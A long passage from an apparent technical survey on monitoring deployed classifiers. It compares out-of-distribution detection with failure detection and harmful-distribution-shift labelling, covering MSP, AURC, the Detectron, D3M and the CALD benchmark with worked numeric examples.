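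For familiar images, d can be small. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) found pairs of networks that differed only in random seed but whose CIFAR-10 accuracy differed by more than 1 percentage point. Out of the 10,000 test images, the more accurate network in each pair must therefore have classified at least 100 correctly that the other got wrong.

Copies of a model can differ much more on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained copies of CLIP to judge whether two objects were the same, changing only the order of the training examples. In two of the set-ups, most of the five copies did well on all three OOD test sets, while one or two did much worse on all three.

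But models also share many mistakes. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) found that ImageNet networks agreed on which images they got wrong far more often than they would if their errors were independent. Changing the architecture affected this agreement little more than random variation in the graphics hardware did. Training data matter more than architecture. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), two different architectures trained on ImageNet made more similar errors than one architecture trained once on ImageNet and once on a restyled version of it. A detector that ignores the model might therefore work fairly well for several models, as long as they share training data.

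*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) shows how much the labels can change when the training data change too. The table gives the percentage of images that each of three classifiers gets right. The images in ImageNet-A belong to ImageNet classes and were chosen because a classifier got them confidently wrong.

| Images | ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | CLIP, ResNet-50 | CLIP, large transformer |
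|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | 72.4 | 59.5 | 75.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 24.1 | 35.5 | 59.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 36.2 | 60.6 | 87.7 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.0 | 22.8 | 70.7 |

Rejecting every ImageNet-A image would be ideal for the ordinary ResNet-50, but it would discard the large CLIP model's correct answers on 71% of the images. The two models' accuracies on ImageNet-R differ by 51.5 points, so a detector that made the same decisions for both would be wrong on at least about 26% of the images for one of them.

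The argument applies to the OOD label, which depends only on the data. It does not apply to most of the common detectors, because MSP, the energy score and the usual Mahalanobis distance all use the deployed model's outputs or features. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) would therefore reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that use only input data. They call methods that use the model's features or outputs out-of-model-scope monitors, and argue that researchers should always test these against the model's errors.

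They built an OOD monitor and an out-of-model-scope monitor for a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Before the model runs, the OOD monitor checks the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges. The out-of-model-scope monitor compares the model's internal values with those recorded during correct detections.

### What a perfect OOD detector catches

Suppose a model gets 5% of the 10,000 ID inputs in a test wrong and 60% of the 10,000 shifted inputs wrong. The OOD label and the error label then disagree on 4,500 inputs.

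| Input | Number | Should a detector flag it under the OOD label? | Under the error label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID, model right | 9,500 | No | No |
| ID, model wrong | 500 | No | Yes |
| Shifted, model right | 4,000 | Yes | No |
| Shifted, model wrong | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |

A perfect OOD detector flags all 10,000 shifted inputs and nothing else. It catches 6,000 of the model's 6,500 errors (92%), but the other 4,000 inputs it flags (40%) are ones the model predicts correctly.

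The 92% depends on the equal mix. If only 1% of 10,000 inputs are shifted, the model makes 495 errors on the 9,900 ID inputs and 60 on the 100 shifted ones. The same perfect detector then catches 60 of 555 errors, or 11%. The figures also depend on the model. With the equal mix, a better model that got 3% of ID inputs and 20% of shifted inputs wrong would make 2,300 errors. The detector would catch 87% of them, but 80% of its alarms would be on correct predictions.

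Guérin and colleagues ran this kind of test on real images. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in turn as the ID data and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three sets contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to make a network fail. Testing two networks on each of the 27 pairings gave 54 scenarios. To simulate a perfect OOD detector, they used the true ID and OOD labels as its output.

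For new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. For changed appearance and adversarial attacks, it missed more errors and also raised many alarms on correct predictions. It raised no such alarms for new classes, because a classifier always gets them wrong.

The new-class result depends partly on how accurate the classifiers were. A perfect OOD detector catches every new-class image, so all the errors it misses are on ID images. With equal numbers of new-class and ID images, the share of errors caught is 1/(1 + e), where e is the error rate on ID images, so a share of 93% corresponds to an error rate of 7.5%. New-class images would probably be much rarer in deployment, which would lower the share.

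The researchers also compared six real monitors under both labels. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and flags any input that falls outside them. It clearly caught the largest share of model errors, but did not stand out similarly at catching OOD inputs. ReAct's advantage was also clearer under the error label. Most of the monitors used the threshold that best balanced precision and recall on the test. An operator could not find this threshold without labelled errors.

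Error labels can help developers build a better monitor as well as test it. Developers usually fit a monitor using all the training images as examples of safe inputs, but the model may misclassify some of them. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also points out that such images lie outside the model's scope. When Guérin and colleagues removed them before fitting Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, and precision stayed at about 68%.

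### Comparing detectors by the errors they let through

AUROC can measure failure detection if the model's errors are the positives. But some methods change the classifier as well as the score, so the set of errors differs between methods. A method that made the classifier worse might add errors that are easy to spot, which would raise its AUROC.

Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). An evaluator sorts the predictions from most to least trusted, accepts some share from the top and measures the error rate among those accepted. AURC is the average error rate over all shares, so lower is better. Suppose four predictions, from most to least trusted, are right, right, wrong and right. The error rate is 0 after one prediction, 0 after two, 1/3 after three and 1/4 after four, so the AURC is 0.146. If the wrong prediction came last, the AURC would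 be 0.063.

The choice of metric can change which method ranks higher. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate how likely the classifier is to be right, has a better AUROC on CIFAR-100 than a version of MSP that averages over many runs with parts of the network switched off at random. But training the network with parts switched off makes the classifier more accurate. The MSP version has an AURC of 6.7%, against 7.3% for ConfidNet, so it lets fewer errors through overall.

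Jaeger and colleagues tested methods from four research fields on six datasets, including wildlife photographs and images of tissue samples. The shifts included image corruption, new classes, and new subclasses of known classes, such as a breed of ape missing from training data that included other apes. No method beat MSP across the whole range. The table shows AURC, in percent, for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100.

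| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Corrupted images | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| New subclasses | 7.0 | 15.8 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8 | 21.9 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5 | 22.2 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 45.6 | 47.0 |

The Mahalanobis distance is better only on the new classes from CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. The new-class tests excluded ID images that the classifier got wrong. The usual OOD protocol rewards a detector for accepting those images, and counting them as errors would have made the new-class results harder to interpret.

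They also found that many earlier comparisons may have underrated MSP because of rounding. A very confident classifier gives many images probabilities so close to 1 that a computer stores them as exactly 1, so those images can no longer be ranked. For a transformer on CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC for failure detection was 85.9% with standard 32-bit numbers and 94.9% with 64-bit numbers.

Averly and Chao ran five detectors on fixed ImageNet classifiers that differed in size, architecture and training. They tested them on eight sets of images from new classes and four sets of images from known classes with a changed appearance. MSP was best at catching misclassified ID images for every classifier, and generally best at separating right from wrong answers on images with a changed appearance. This fits its lead in the failure-detection tests on ImageNet-OOD. No detector was consistently best on new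 classes.

More accurate classifiers usually had errors that were easier to detect. However, GradNorm missed more errors when the classifier was more accurate, and a newer training method for ResNet-50 raised its accuracy but made its errors harder to detect.

Averly and Chao also set the threshold so that 95% of correctly classified ID images pass, rather than 95% of all ID images. Such images tend to have higher confidence, so the threshold can be stricter, and every detector let fewer new-class images pass. MSP improved the most and performed about as well as the more recent scores.

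### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, a newer comparison, tested 22 scores under the protocol of Jaeger and colleagues. It also found that MSP and similar simple probability scores were best at finding misclassified test images, on both convolutional networks and transformers. For OOD images, scores based on logits or features did better, and the best type depended on the network and how far the images were from the training data. A developer who wants to catch both kinds of error may therefore need more than one score.

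*ViLU* (2025) tested failure detection on CLIP's predictions for 13 image datasets. MCM, the softmax score for CLIP, beat two more complex error detectors. Methods trained to predict when CLIP is likely to fail did better still.

In robotics, *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) tests how well unfamiliarity predicts failure over whole tasks. A model controlled a simulated robot arm in 6,000 runs under 12 shifts, which moved objects, changed the surroundings or altered an object's colour, texture or size. Each run's label was whether the robot failed its task. The table shows AUROC for two detectors that measure unfamiliarity and for the paper's own method, which makes small random changes to the model's weights and measures how much the planned actions then disagree.

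| Detector | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to clusters of familiar features | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Random network distillation | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Disagreement after weight changes | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The clustering detector was worse than chance under three of the 12 shifts, where failed runs tended to look more familiar than successful ones. But unfamiliarity predicted failure well in a test on a real robot. After training the model to pick up a green cup, Lee and Har gave it a black one, and it failed in 20 of 50 attempts. Random network distillation, which trains one network to imitate another on familiar features and uses its error on new features as the score, had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.86 for their own method. They suggest that unfamiliarity may be more closely related to failure when there is a single task in a controlled setting.

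An unfamiliarity score can also improve a detector that looks for failures directly. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested guard models, which classify a language model's behaviour as acceptable or not. Adding two OOD scores, one based on the text's improbability and one on Mahalanobis distance, raised the average detection rate for failures by 7 percentage points and helped on all but one dataset.

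Even a whole dataset of unfamiliar inputs may not increase a model's error. In 111 of the 264 shifted settings in *MOOD*, the benchmark for predicting properties of materials, the model's average error was no higher than on in-distribution data. A detector still scores better on an OOD test if it flags all the materials in those settings.

### When new classes matter in their own right

Li and colleagues object to treating OOD detection as a substitute for failure detection. They regard whether an input comes from outside the training distribution as a separate question. Yang and colleagues likewise built ImageNet-OOD to test the detection of new classes in its own right.

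Data collection is one practical reason to flag unusual inputs that the model handles correctly. A company that runs a fleet of cars may want to save every picture of a tandem bicycle for the next round of training, even if its cars already steer around tandems safely. If the cars' detection system had to find only "something to avoid" and did so correctly, an error label would be the wrong target because it would not mark those pictures. Jaeger and colleagues object to outlier labels in tests of failure detection, but accept them for anomaly detection where there is no classifier whose mistakes matter.

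For safety, some evaluations that label inputs by classifier error make an exception for new classes. *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues, 2021) scored monitors on both detecting OOD images and preventing wrong answers, across 79 test sets. It counted every alarm on a new class as correct, whatever the classifier's answer. Averly and Chao also counted all new-class images as ones to reject.

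This rule limits how much the labels depend on the model. Two classifiers with the same list of classes are both wrong on every input from a new class, so swapping one for the other can change the labels only for known classes, whether familiar or changed in appearance. The rule also ensures that the perfect OOD detector raises no false alarms on new classes, so that result isn't evidence that new classes are especially dangerous.

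*OOD Detectors Are Best Used Runtime Verifiers, Not Semantic Shift Classifiers* argues that researchers should focus on changes in appearance that make a network less accurate. It reasons that a network can predict reliably only where the training data support it, and that OOD detectors measure this support. The robot results suggest that such a measure can be useful, but also that successful runs can look unfamiliar.

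### Inputs without a correct answer

An error label requires a correct answer to compare with the prediction, and some inputs have none. Ferreira and colleagues include images that have lost their meaning because of a sensor fault, such as completely black ones. As with thick fog, copying the label from the original photograph doesn't help, because a classifier could match that label only by luck. An OOD label avoids this problem because a tester can mark a black image as unlike the training data without deciding what it shows.

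Ordinary test images can also lack a correct class. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) reports that annotators in a new round of labelling could not assign 2,597 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to any of the thousand classes. Benchmarks still give each of these images a class label and count a classifier as correct if it predicts that label. These images make up about 5% of the validation set, which is as large as the ID error rate in the worked example.

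For tasks other than classification, researchers must also decide what counts as an error. In the runway test, Dario and colleagues count a detection as correct if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes is at least 0.7 of their combined area. Most applications use a threshold of 0.5. A box with an overlap of 0.6 would be an error in their test but correct under the usual rule, even though the aircraft receives the same box.

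The label, unlike a detector's score, is also unavailable while the system is running, because nobody has yet supplied the correct answer. A developer can calculate error labels only for annotated inputs, which may not include the unfamiliar objects that matter most.

### Errors that cause no harm

Even accurate error labels can be poor hazard labels. Suppose 650 of the 6,500 errors in the worked example could cause a crash and the rest are harmless, such as labelling a tandem as a cyclist. The ideal monitor rejects all 6,500, so nine in ten of its alarms are for harmless errors. Since it gives every error the same score, its AUROC for separating dangerous errors from harmless ones is 0.5.

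An accident can also follow a correct prediction. If the car recognises a pedestrian only after it is too late to stop, the classifier is right, so the error label marks the image as benign.

The label in Lee and Har's real-robot test is closer to an outcome, but it still combines different kinds of failure. A run counted as a failure if the robot had not put the cup in the box after 35 rounds of planning, or if someone stopped it early for safety. A robot that hovered harmlessly over the table for all 35 rounds therefore got the same label as one the researchers had to stop.

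## Labelling a shift by how much accuracy it costs

A car's classifier makes some mistakes even on ordinary roads, so one wrong answer doesn't show that conditions have changed. To label a whole shift, a test compares accuracy over batches of inputs. If a model's accuracy is a₀ on familiar data and a₁ on shifted data, the cost of the shift is

Δ = a₀ − a₁

The test labels the shift harmful if Δ exceeds a set limit. With a limit of five percentage points, a new city that lowers the classifier's accuracy from 95% to 94% is a benign shift, and a first snowfall that lowers it to 80% is a harmful one. The label can help an operator decide when to retrain the model or take it out of service, but it doesn't help a car decide whether to brake for a particular ladder.

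### Malignant and benign shifts

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, called shifts that damage a model's predictions malignant and the rest benign. They mainly studied how to detect any shift at all. In one of their methods, a "domain classifier" learns to tell familiar data from new data. If it beats chance on held-out examples, the distribution has changed. To judge whether the change is harmful, they proposed a second stage:

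1. Rank the new inputs by how confidently the domain classifier assigns them to the new data.
2. Obtain correct labels for the top-ranked inputs.
3. Measure the deployed model's accuracy on those inputs.
4. Suspect a malignant shift if the accuracy is below a limit set by the user.

This method requires labels for only a few inputs, but those inputs are the strangest in the batch. Suppose 10% of the images in a batch are foggy, and the model gets 60% of the foggy images and 95% of the others right. If the foggy images rank first, the method estimates an accuracy of 60%, although the true accuracy for the batch is 91.5%. The method can also overestimate accuracy. If a new camera stamps a harmless logo on some images, those may rank first and push the foggy ones out of the sample. A random sample would avoid both problems but would need more labels. The researchers call their method a heuristic.

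### Forcing a second model to disagree

Later methods need no labels for the new data. They assume that if the training data determine how to classify a batch, any model that fits those data should classify it in much the same way. If a second model can fit the training data and still disagree with the first on the new batch, the training data provide little support for the first model's predictions there.

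Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this into a test called the Detectron. They define a harmful covariate shift as a change in the inputs that may weaken a model's ability to generalise. The test works as follows:

1. Train a new classifier of the same type as the deployed one to be right on the training data and to contradict the deployed model on the new batch.
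2. Give the training data priority. For a batch of m inputs, each disagreement has a weight of 1/(m + 1), so contradicting the whole batch is worth less than getting one more training example right.
3. Train further classifiers, each on the inputs that no earlier one has contradicted, and record the share of the batch that at least one of them contradicts.
4. Do the same with a batch of unseen familiar inputs, and raise an alarm if the share is significantly higher for the new batch.

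With N classes, the loss that encourages disagreement is −1/(N − 1) × Σ log p_c, where the sum covers every class c except the one the deployed model predicts. It is lowest when the new classifier spreads its probability evenly over the other classes.

Ginsberg and colleagues report that the Detectron beat earlier shift detectors, particularly with as few as ten new inputs. But disagreement shows only that the training data don't settle an input's label. The deployed model may still be right about a tandem bicycle even if another model could have fitted the same data and called it something else. The paper's theorem therefore establishes only that the inputs have shifted, not that accuracy has fallen.

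The Detectron also needs the training data each time it runs, which may be a problem for a hospital that must protect patient records. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, removed this requirement with a monitor called D3M. They train the classifier's last layer to produce a range of plausible outputs for each input. For a familiar batch, D3M samples many sets of predictions from that range, compares each set with the model's usual predictions and keeps the highest disagreement rate. It repeats this on many familiar batches and records the results. In use, D3M raises an alarm if a new batch's highest disagreement rate falls in the top few percent of those recorded.

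One of their tests used a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. The correct labels take two weeks to arrive, so a warning that doesn't need them is valuable. The researchers report few alarms on shifts that didn't make the model worse, and they prove that D3M resists such false alarms under certain assumptions about the shift.

### Tracking risk over time

Another problem is that repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. If a test has a 5% false-alarm rate and an operator runs it on 20 independent batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Sequential tests control the false-alarm rate over the whole monitoring period. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) presents one that works with any measure of risk the user chooses. The test needs some correct labels, which may arrive late.

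*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) removes the need for labels and defines a shift as harmful if the average risk so far exceeds the risk on familiar data by more than a tolerance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also compares these two risks, and aims to raise correct alarms sooner.

An error rate averaged since the start of deployment reacts slowly to sudden changes. Suppose a model's error rate is 5% for 900 predictions and then jumps to 25%, and the tolerance is a rise of 5 points. The average doesn't reach 10% until 300 predictions after the jump. The model makes about 75 errors in those 300 predictions, instead of the usual 15.

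### CALD, step by step

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduced CALD (Calibrated Anchor-Loss Disagreement), a monitor for prior-fitted networks (PFNs), which classify the rows of a table. Developers train a PFN once, on millions of synthetic tables. A user then gives it some labelled rows along with the new rows to classify, without training it further. The researchers tested two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL.

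CALD comes from the same research group as the Detectron and D3M, and it also forces a model to disagree with itself. But instead of counting disagreements, it measures how well the model still does on familiar rows. The user supplies 1,024 labelled familiar rows as context and another 128 as an "anchor set". The procedure is then:

1. Take a batch of 128 other familiar rows and record the model's predictions for them.
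2. Adjust the decoder, the last part of the network, in 50 small steps. Each step aims to reduce the sum of two losses. The anchor loss is low when the model is right on the anchor rows, and the disagreement loss is low when it contradicts its recorded predictions on the batch.
3. Record the final anchor loss and restore the original decoder.
4. Repeat this for 50 familiar batches. The 50 anchor losses form the calibration record.
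5. When a new unlabelled batch arrives, run steps 1 to 3 on it.
6. Raise an alarm if its anchor loss is below the 5th percentile of the record.

A low anchor loss raises the alarm because it suggests that the batch differs from the anchor set. If the batch's rows resemble the anchor rows, training the model to change its answers on the batch also pushes it towards mistakes on the anchor set, so the anchor loss stays high. If the batch is very different, the model can change its answers there without affecting the anchor rows, and the anchor loss falls.

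The effect of one step makes this precise. Let g_a and g_e be the gradients of the anchor loss and the disagreement loss, and η the step size. The anchor loss then changes by about

−η (‖g_a‖² + g_a · g_e)

When ‖g_a‖² is 1, the anchor loss falls by 0.4η if the two gradients conflict with g_a · g_e = −0.6, and by η if they are unrelated and g_a · g_e = 0. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the disagreement loss, the AUROC for telling shifted batches from familiar ones dropped to exactly 0.5 on all five datasets they tested.

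They also prove that, with K calibration batches and a target rate α, the chance of a false alarm on a familiar batch is at most α + 1/(K + 1), which is 7.0% here. This limit applies only when there is no shift, so CALD could raise an alarm on every benign shift without violating it. Another theorem guarantees a lower average anchor loss for batches far enough from the familiar data, but its condition failed on all ten datasets where the researchers checked it. The case for CALD therefore depends on its test results.

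### Fourteen shifts with a measured cost

The CALD benchmark is a good example to follow because its labels depend on how each shift affected a model's accuracy. The researchers measured TabPFN's accuracy before and after each of 14 shifts, usually on 1,280 rows each time. For images and text, another network first converted each item into a row of numbers.

| Dataset | Familiar data | Shifted data | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
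|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Men | Women | 82.0 | 91.4 |
| Diabetes | Emergency admissions | Elective admissions | 88.6 | 90.9 |
| Amazon | Reviews by one group | Reviews by other people | 64.5 | 63.0 |
| Credit Default | University graduates | Graduate-school clients | 84.7 | 81.9 |
| Folktables | One US state | Another US state | 79.9 | 76.8 |
| Bank | Calls in May–August 2008 | Calls in October–November 2008 | 90.2 | 85.9 |
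| CelebA | Blond men, non-blond women | Non-blond men, blond women | 95.2 | 90.8 |
| CivilComments | No mention of identity groups | Mentions of identity groups | 91.8 | 84.4 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue images, three hospitals | Tissue images, another hospital | 95.3 | 86.4 |
| Waterbirds | Birds on their usual background | Birds on the other background | 98.8 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Original test images | A later collection | 79.5 | 67.0 |
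| UCI Heart | Patients in Cleveland | Patients in Hungary | 82.4 | 66.8 |
| PACS | Photographs | Paintings, cartoons, sketches | 99.8 | 72.0 |
| Covertype | Forest at 2,000–2,500 m | Forest above 3,000 m | 90.4 | 6.9 |

The harm threshold comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray by chance. If there is no shift, the chance that accuracy measured on N rows exceeds accuracy measured on another N rows by more than t is at most exp(−Nt²). Setting this to 0.05 and solving for t gives the threshold:

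Δ* = √(ln 20 / N)

For N = 1,280, this is √(2.996/1,280) = 0.0484, or about 4.8 points. The first seven shifts in the table are below the threshold, so the benchmark labels them benign, and it labels the other seven harmful. A detector should raise an alarm for the harmful shifts only.

### Alarms on harmful shifts and silence on benign ones

Nguyen and colleagues compared CALD with 15 existing detectors, setting each detector's threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of familiar batches. The table below averages their published rates separately over the seven harmful shifts and the seven benign ones. The last column is the mean of the two rates, which equals the AUROC for harmful against benign shifts.

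| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts (%) | Silence on benign shifts (%) | AUROC, harmful against benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 86 | 14 | 0.50 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 94 | 17 | 0.56 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 65 | 61 | 0.63 |
| GradOrth | 76 | 64 | 0.70 |
| MSP | 95 | 45 | 0.70 |
| CALD on TabPFN | 77 | 47 | 0.62 |
| CALD on TabICL | 95 | 57 | 0.76 |

Maximum mean discrepancy measures the distance between two sets of features. Relative Mahalanobis distance corrects ordinary Mahalanobis distance for how unusual an input is overall. GradOrth measures how far an input's features lie along the main directions of features from familiar inputs.

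Nearest-neighbour distance flags 86% of the harmful batches but also 86% of the benign ones, so it does no better than chance at telling them apart. A test with only harmful shifts would not have shown this. CALD on TabICL has the best balance in the table between detecting harmful batches and ignoring benign ones, but on TabPFN it does worse than MSP.

The Adult shift accounts for much of CALD's advantage. TabPFN became 9.4 points more accurate under this shift, so a monitor for lost accuracy should not raise an alarm. Twelve of the 15 existing detectors raised one every time, while CALD never did. CALD's anchor loss separated the men's data from the women's perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but the loss was higher for the women's data and CALD raises an alarm only when the loss is low. Its silence therefore does not show that CALD can identify harmless shifts. Without the Adult shift,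 the average silence rate on benign shifts is 50% for CALD on TabICL and 52% for MSP.

The comparison on Adult may also be unfair to some of the older detectors. The researchers adjusted the direction of those scores so that every AUROC was at least 0.5, which means a confidence score may have raised alarms because confidence went up. In a separate experiment on TabPFN, an alarm triggered only by a fall in confidence never went off on Adult.

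CALD failed clearly on two other benign shifts. It raised no alarm in at most 8% of cases on Diabetes, where accuracy rose by 2.3 points, and in at most 2% on Bank, where accuracy fell by only 4.4 points although the calls before and after the 2008 financial crisis differ in many ways. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge both failures and claim only that CALD offers the best trade-off among the methods they tested.

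To reduce these false alarms, they added a second signal, the drop in the model's average confidence from the anchor rows to the new batch. This experiment used TabPFN and included a second version of Camelyon17, for a total of eight harmful shifts.

| Signal | Alarms on harmful shifts (%) | Silence on benign shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor loss | 80 | 50 |
| Fall in confidence | 97 | 76 |
| Both required | 77 | 83 |

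Requiring both signals ended the false alarms on Diabetes but didn't help on Bank, where the model's confidence fell much more than its accuracy. The fall in confidence alone did better than the anchor loss on both measures, and it needs no fine-tuning. A CALD check with TabPFN takes 8.4 seconds per batch on an H100 GPU, while the slowest of the older detectors takes 0.67 seconds. The confidence signal would raise no alarm if an overconfident model stayed confident while its accuracy collapsed.

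### A step size chosen with known shifts

CALD's main results also depend on a step size that a deployed monitor could not choose in the same way, because the selection rule requires batches already known to be shifted. For each dataset and model, the researchers tried step sizes of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 and kept the largest one that gave a stable signal. They counted a signal as stable if the average anchor losses for familiar and shifted batches switched order at most twice in the last 20 steps. The limit on false alarms does not cover this choice.

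A fixed step size of 0.001 avoids the problem. Across 30 dataset-model combinations, it lowered the average AUROC for detecting a shift by only 0.005. On unshifted data, the average false-alarm rate stayed between 6.4% and 6.8% under four kinds of stress, such as batches whose rows were correlated in time.

Individual results changed much more than the average. With TabPFN, the alarm rate fell from 100% to 37% on the PACS drawings and paintings, and from 71% to 29% on the heart patients. It rose from 19% to 100% on Camelyon17. An operator monitoring one hospital depends on that hospital's result, so a stable average offers little reassurance. The fixed-step figures are the better guide to what a user could expect.

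### Why the size of a shift does not determine its cost

Nguyen and colleagues prove a lemma that helps explain why CALD raises alarms on benign shifts. The argument has four steps:

1. Fix the model. It is then either right or wrong on every possible pair of an input and its correct label. Call the pairs it gets wrong the mistake region.
2. The model's error rate is the share of the data that falls in the mistake region.
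3. A shift changes how common each pair is, but not whether the model gets it right.
4. The loss of accuracy is therefore the share of the data in the mistake region after the shift, minus the share before it.

Let r be how many times as common a pair is after the shift as before, and let e be 1 if the model gets the pair wrong and 0 otherwise. Then Δ is the average of (r − 1) × e over the familiar data. Pairs the model gets right add nothing to Δ, however much their frequency changes.

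Two shifts in a driving system's data show the effect.

| Scene | Classifier | Before | After shift A | After shift B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in daylight | Right | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| Car at dusk | Right | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Pedestrian in fog | Wrong | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Each shift moves 30% of the data, but accuracy stays at 90% after shift A and falls to 60% after shift B. Foggy pedestrians become four times as common in shift B, so the formula gives Δ = (4 − 1) × 0.10 = 0.30. A monitor that measures only how far the data move would treat the two shifts alike. It would also raise an alarm if the foggy scenes disappeared, although accuracy would rise to 100%.

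The researchers conclude that no monitor of features alone can track harm perfectly. This conclusion needs one more premise besides the lemma, because developers could use labelled examples to find part of the mistake region. If they know that the classifier misses pedestrians in fog, they can build a monitor that counts foggy images. But the mistake region consists of inputs paired with their correct labels, and new inputs arrive without labels. A monitor of features cannot detect a change in the correct labels alone, as when a new law redefines the lane marking.

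An experiment with TabPFN confirmed this. The researchers swapped the class labels of the test data and left the inputs alone, which lowered accuracy by 52 to 98 points on ten datasets. CALD missed this shift on nine of them, where its AUROC stayed within 0.03 of its value with no shift. They then changed how common each class was, which barely affected accuracy, and CALD detected this shift with an AUROC of at least 0.92 on seven of the ten.

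### Harmful and benign shifts of the same size

If the harmful shifts in a test are also the largest, a detector can score well just by measuring the size of the shift. To rule this out, Nguyen and colleagues made artificial data with two features and two classes, and matched the harmful and benign shifts in size. They created the harmful shifts by rotating the boundary between the classes, and the benign ones by sliding the inputs along the boundary, which leaves each input on its original side.

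CALD's AUROC for detecting a harmful shift rose steadily from 0.5 to 1 as accuracy fell further. The AUROC stayed near 0.5 for a benign shift of 0.7 standard deviations, but benign shifts of 2.1 and 7.1 standard deviations caused false alarms. CALD therefore separates harmful shifts from benign ones only when the benign shift is small.

The real datasets show the same limit. On Diabetes, where accuracy rose, TabPFN's average anchor loss differed by 0.352 between familiar and shifted batches. On Camelyon17, where accuracy fell by 8.9 points, the difference was only 0.069. Matched pairs would be useful in other benchmarks, because a detector that responds only to the size of a shift cannot tell the two shifts in a pair apart.

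### A threshold that depends on the sample

The benchmark's harm threshold is the smallest drop in accuracy that the researchers could reliably distinguish from chance, which isn't necessarily the smallest drop that matters. This threshold shrinks as the sample grows. The table shows how the labels would change with sample size if the measured accuracies stayed the same.

| Rows in each sample | Threshold (points) | Harmful shifts out of 14 |
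|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.7 | 6 |
| 1,280 | 4.8 | 7 |
| 12,800 | 1.5 | 11 |
| 128,000 | 0.5 | 12 |

With 12,800 rows, the same monitor would be scored differently on the same shifts. Bank would count as harmful, so CALD's alarms there would become correct, and its lack of alarms on Folktables with TabPFN would become a failure.

Nguyen and colleagues call the threshold conservative because it rarely labels a shift harmful by chance. For safety, however, it is not conservative, because it counts any loss of accuracy too small to confirm as benign. On CelebA, TabPFN's error rate almost doubled, from 4.8% to 9.2%, and the benchmark still treats raising no alarm as the correct response.

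A better procedure would first set the largest acceptable loss of accuracy, as the sequential tests do with their tolerance. The test's builders could then label a shift only if a confidence interval for the loss lies entirely on one side of that limit, and mark the others as undecided.

The label also depends on the model. A version of TabPFN trained to cope with gradual change lost 7.3 points of accuracy on CelebA, enough to make the shift harmful under the same threshold. The labels are based on the published accuracies of the standard TabPFN, but the researchers also use them to judge CALD on TabICL.

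### Harm that average accuracy hides

A small average loss in accuracy can hide a large loss for some people. Suppose a hospital's model is 90% accurate for everyone. After a shift, it is 92% accurate for the 900 patients in one group and 60% for the 100 in another. Overall accuracy falls to 88.8%, a loss of only 1.2 points, so this shift would count as benign under the benchmark's threshold.

A model can fail on a group even when its overall accuracy rises. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the gain on Adult may partly reflect the smaller share of high earners among women in the 1994 census. If 10% of women had high incomes, a model that labelled every woman a low earner would be 90% accurate and wrong about every high earner. Adult is the dataset on which a detector should most clearly raise no alarm, yet it could still contain a group that the model fails. Calculating the loss separately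 for each group and each class can reveal this.

A larger drop in accuracy also doesn't necessarily mean more injuries. The largest drop in the benchmark, 83.5 points, comes from a shift that makes a model name the wrong type of forest. A one-point drop would count as benign, but if a fleet of cars passes 10,000 pedestrians a day and misses one more in every hundred, it misses 100 more pedestrians a day.

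Labelling a shift by risk instead of accuracy reflects harm more closely. With the method in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, an operator could give a missed pedestrian a weight of 100 and a tandem labelled as an ordinary bicycle a weight of 0. The weights would still depend only on the classifier's outputs, so a missed pedestrian would count just as much even if the car's radar had already triggered the brakes.

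## Labelling an alarm by what happens to the whole system

A test has to follow the whole vehicle until the encounter is over, with and without the alarm, and compare the outcomes, to account for what the radar, the brakes and other traffic do. An alarm is useful if it makes the outcome safer, regardless of whether the input was unfamiliar or the classifier was wrong.

### Why one error can be harmless or fatal

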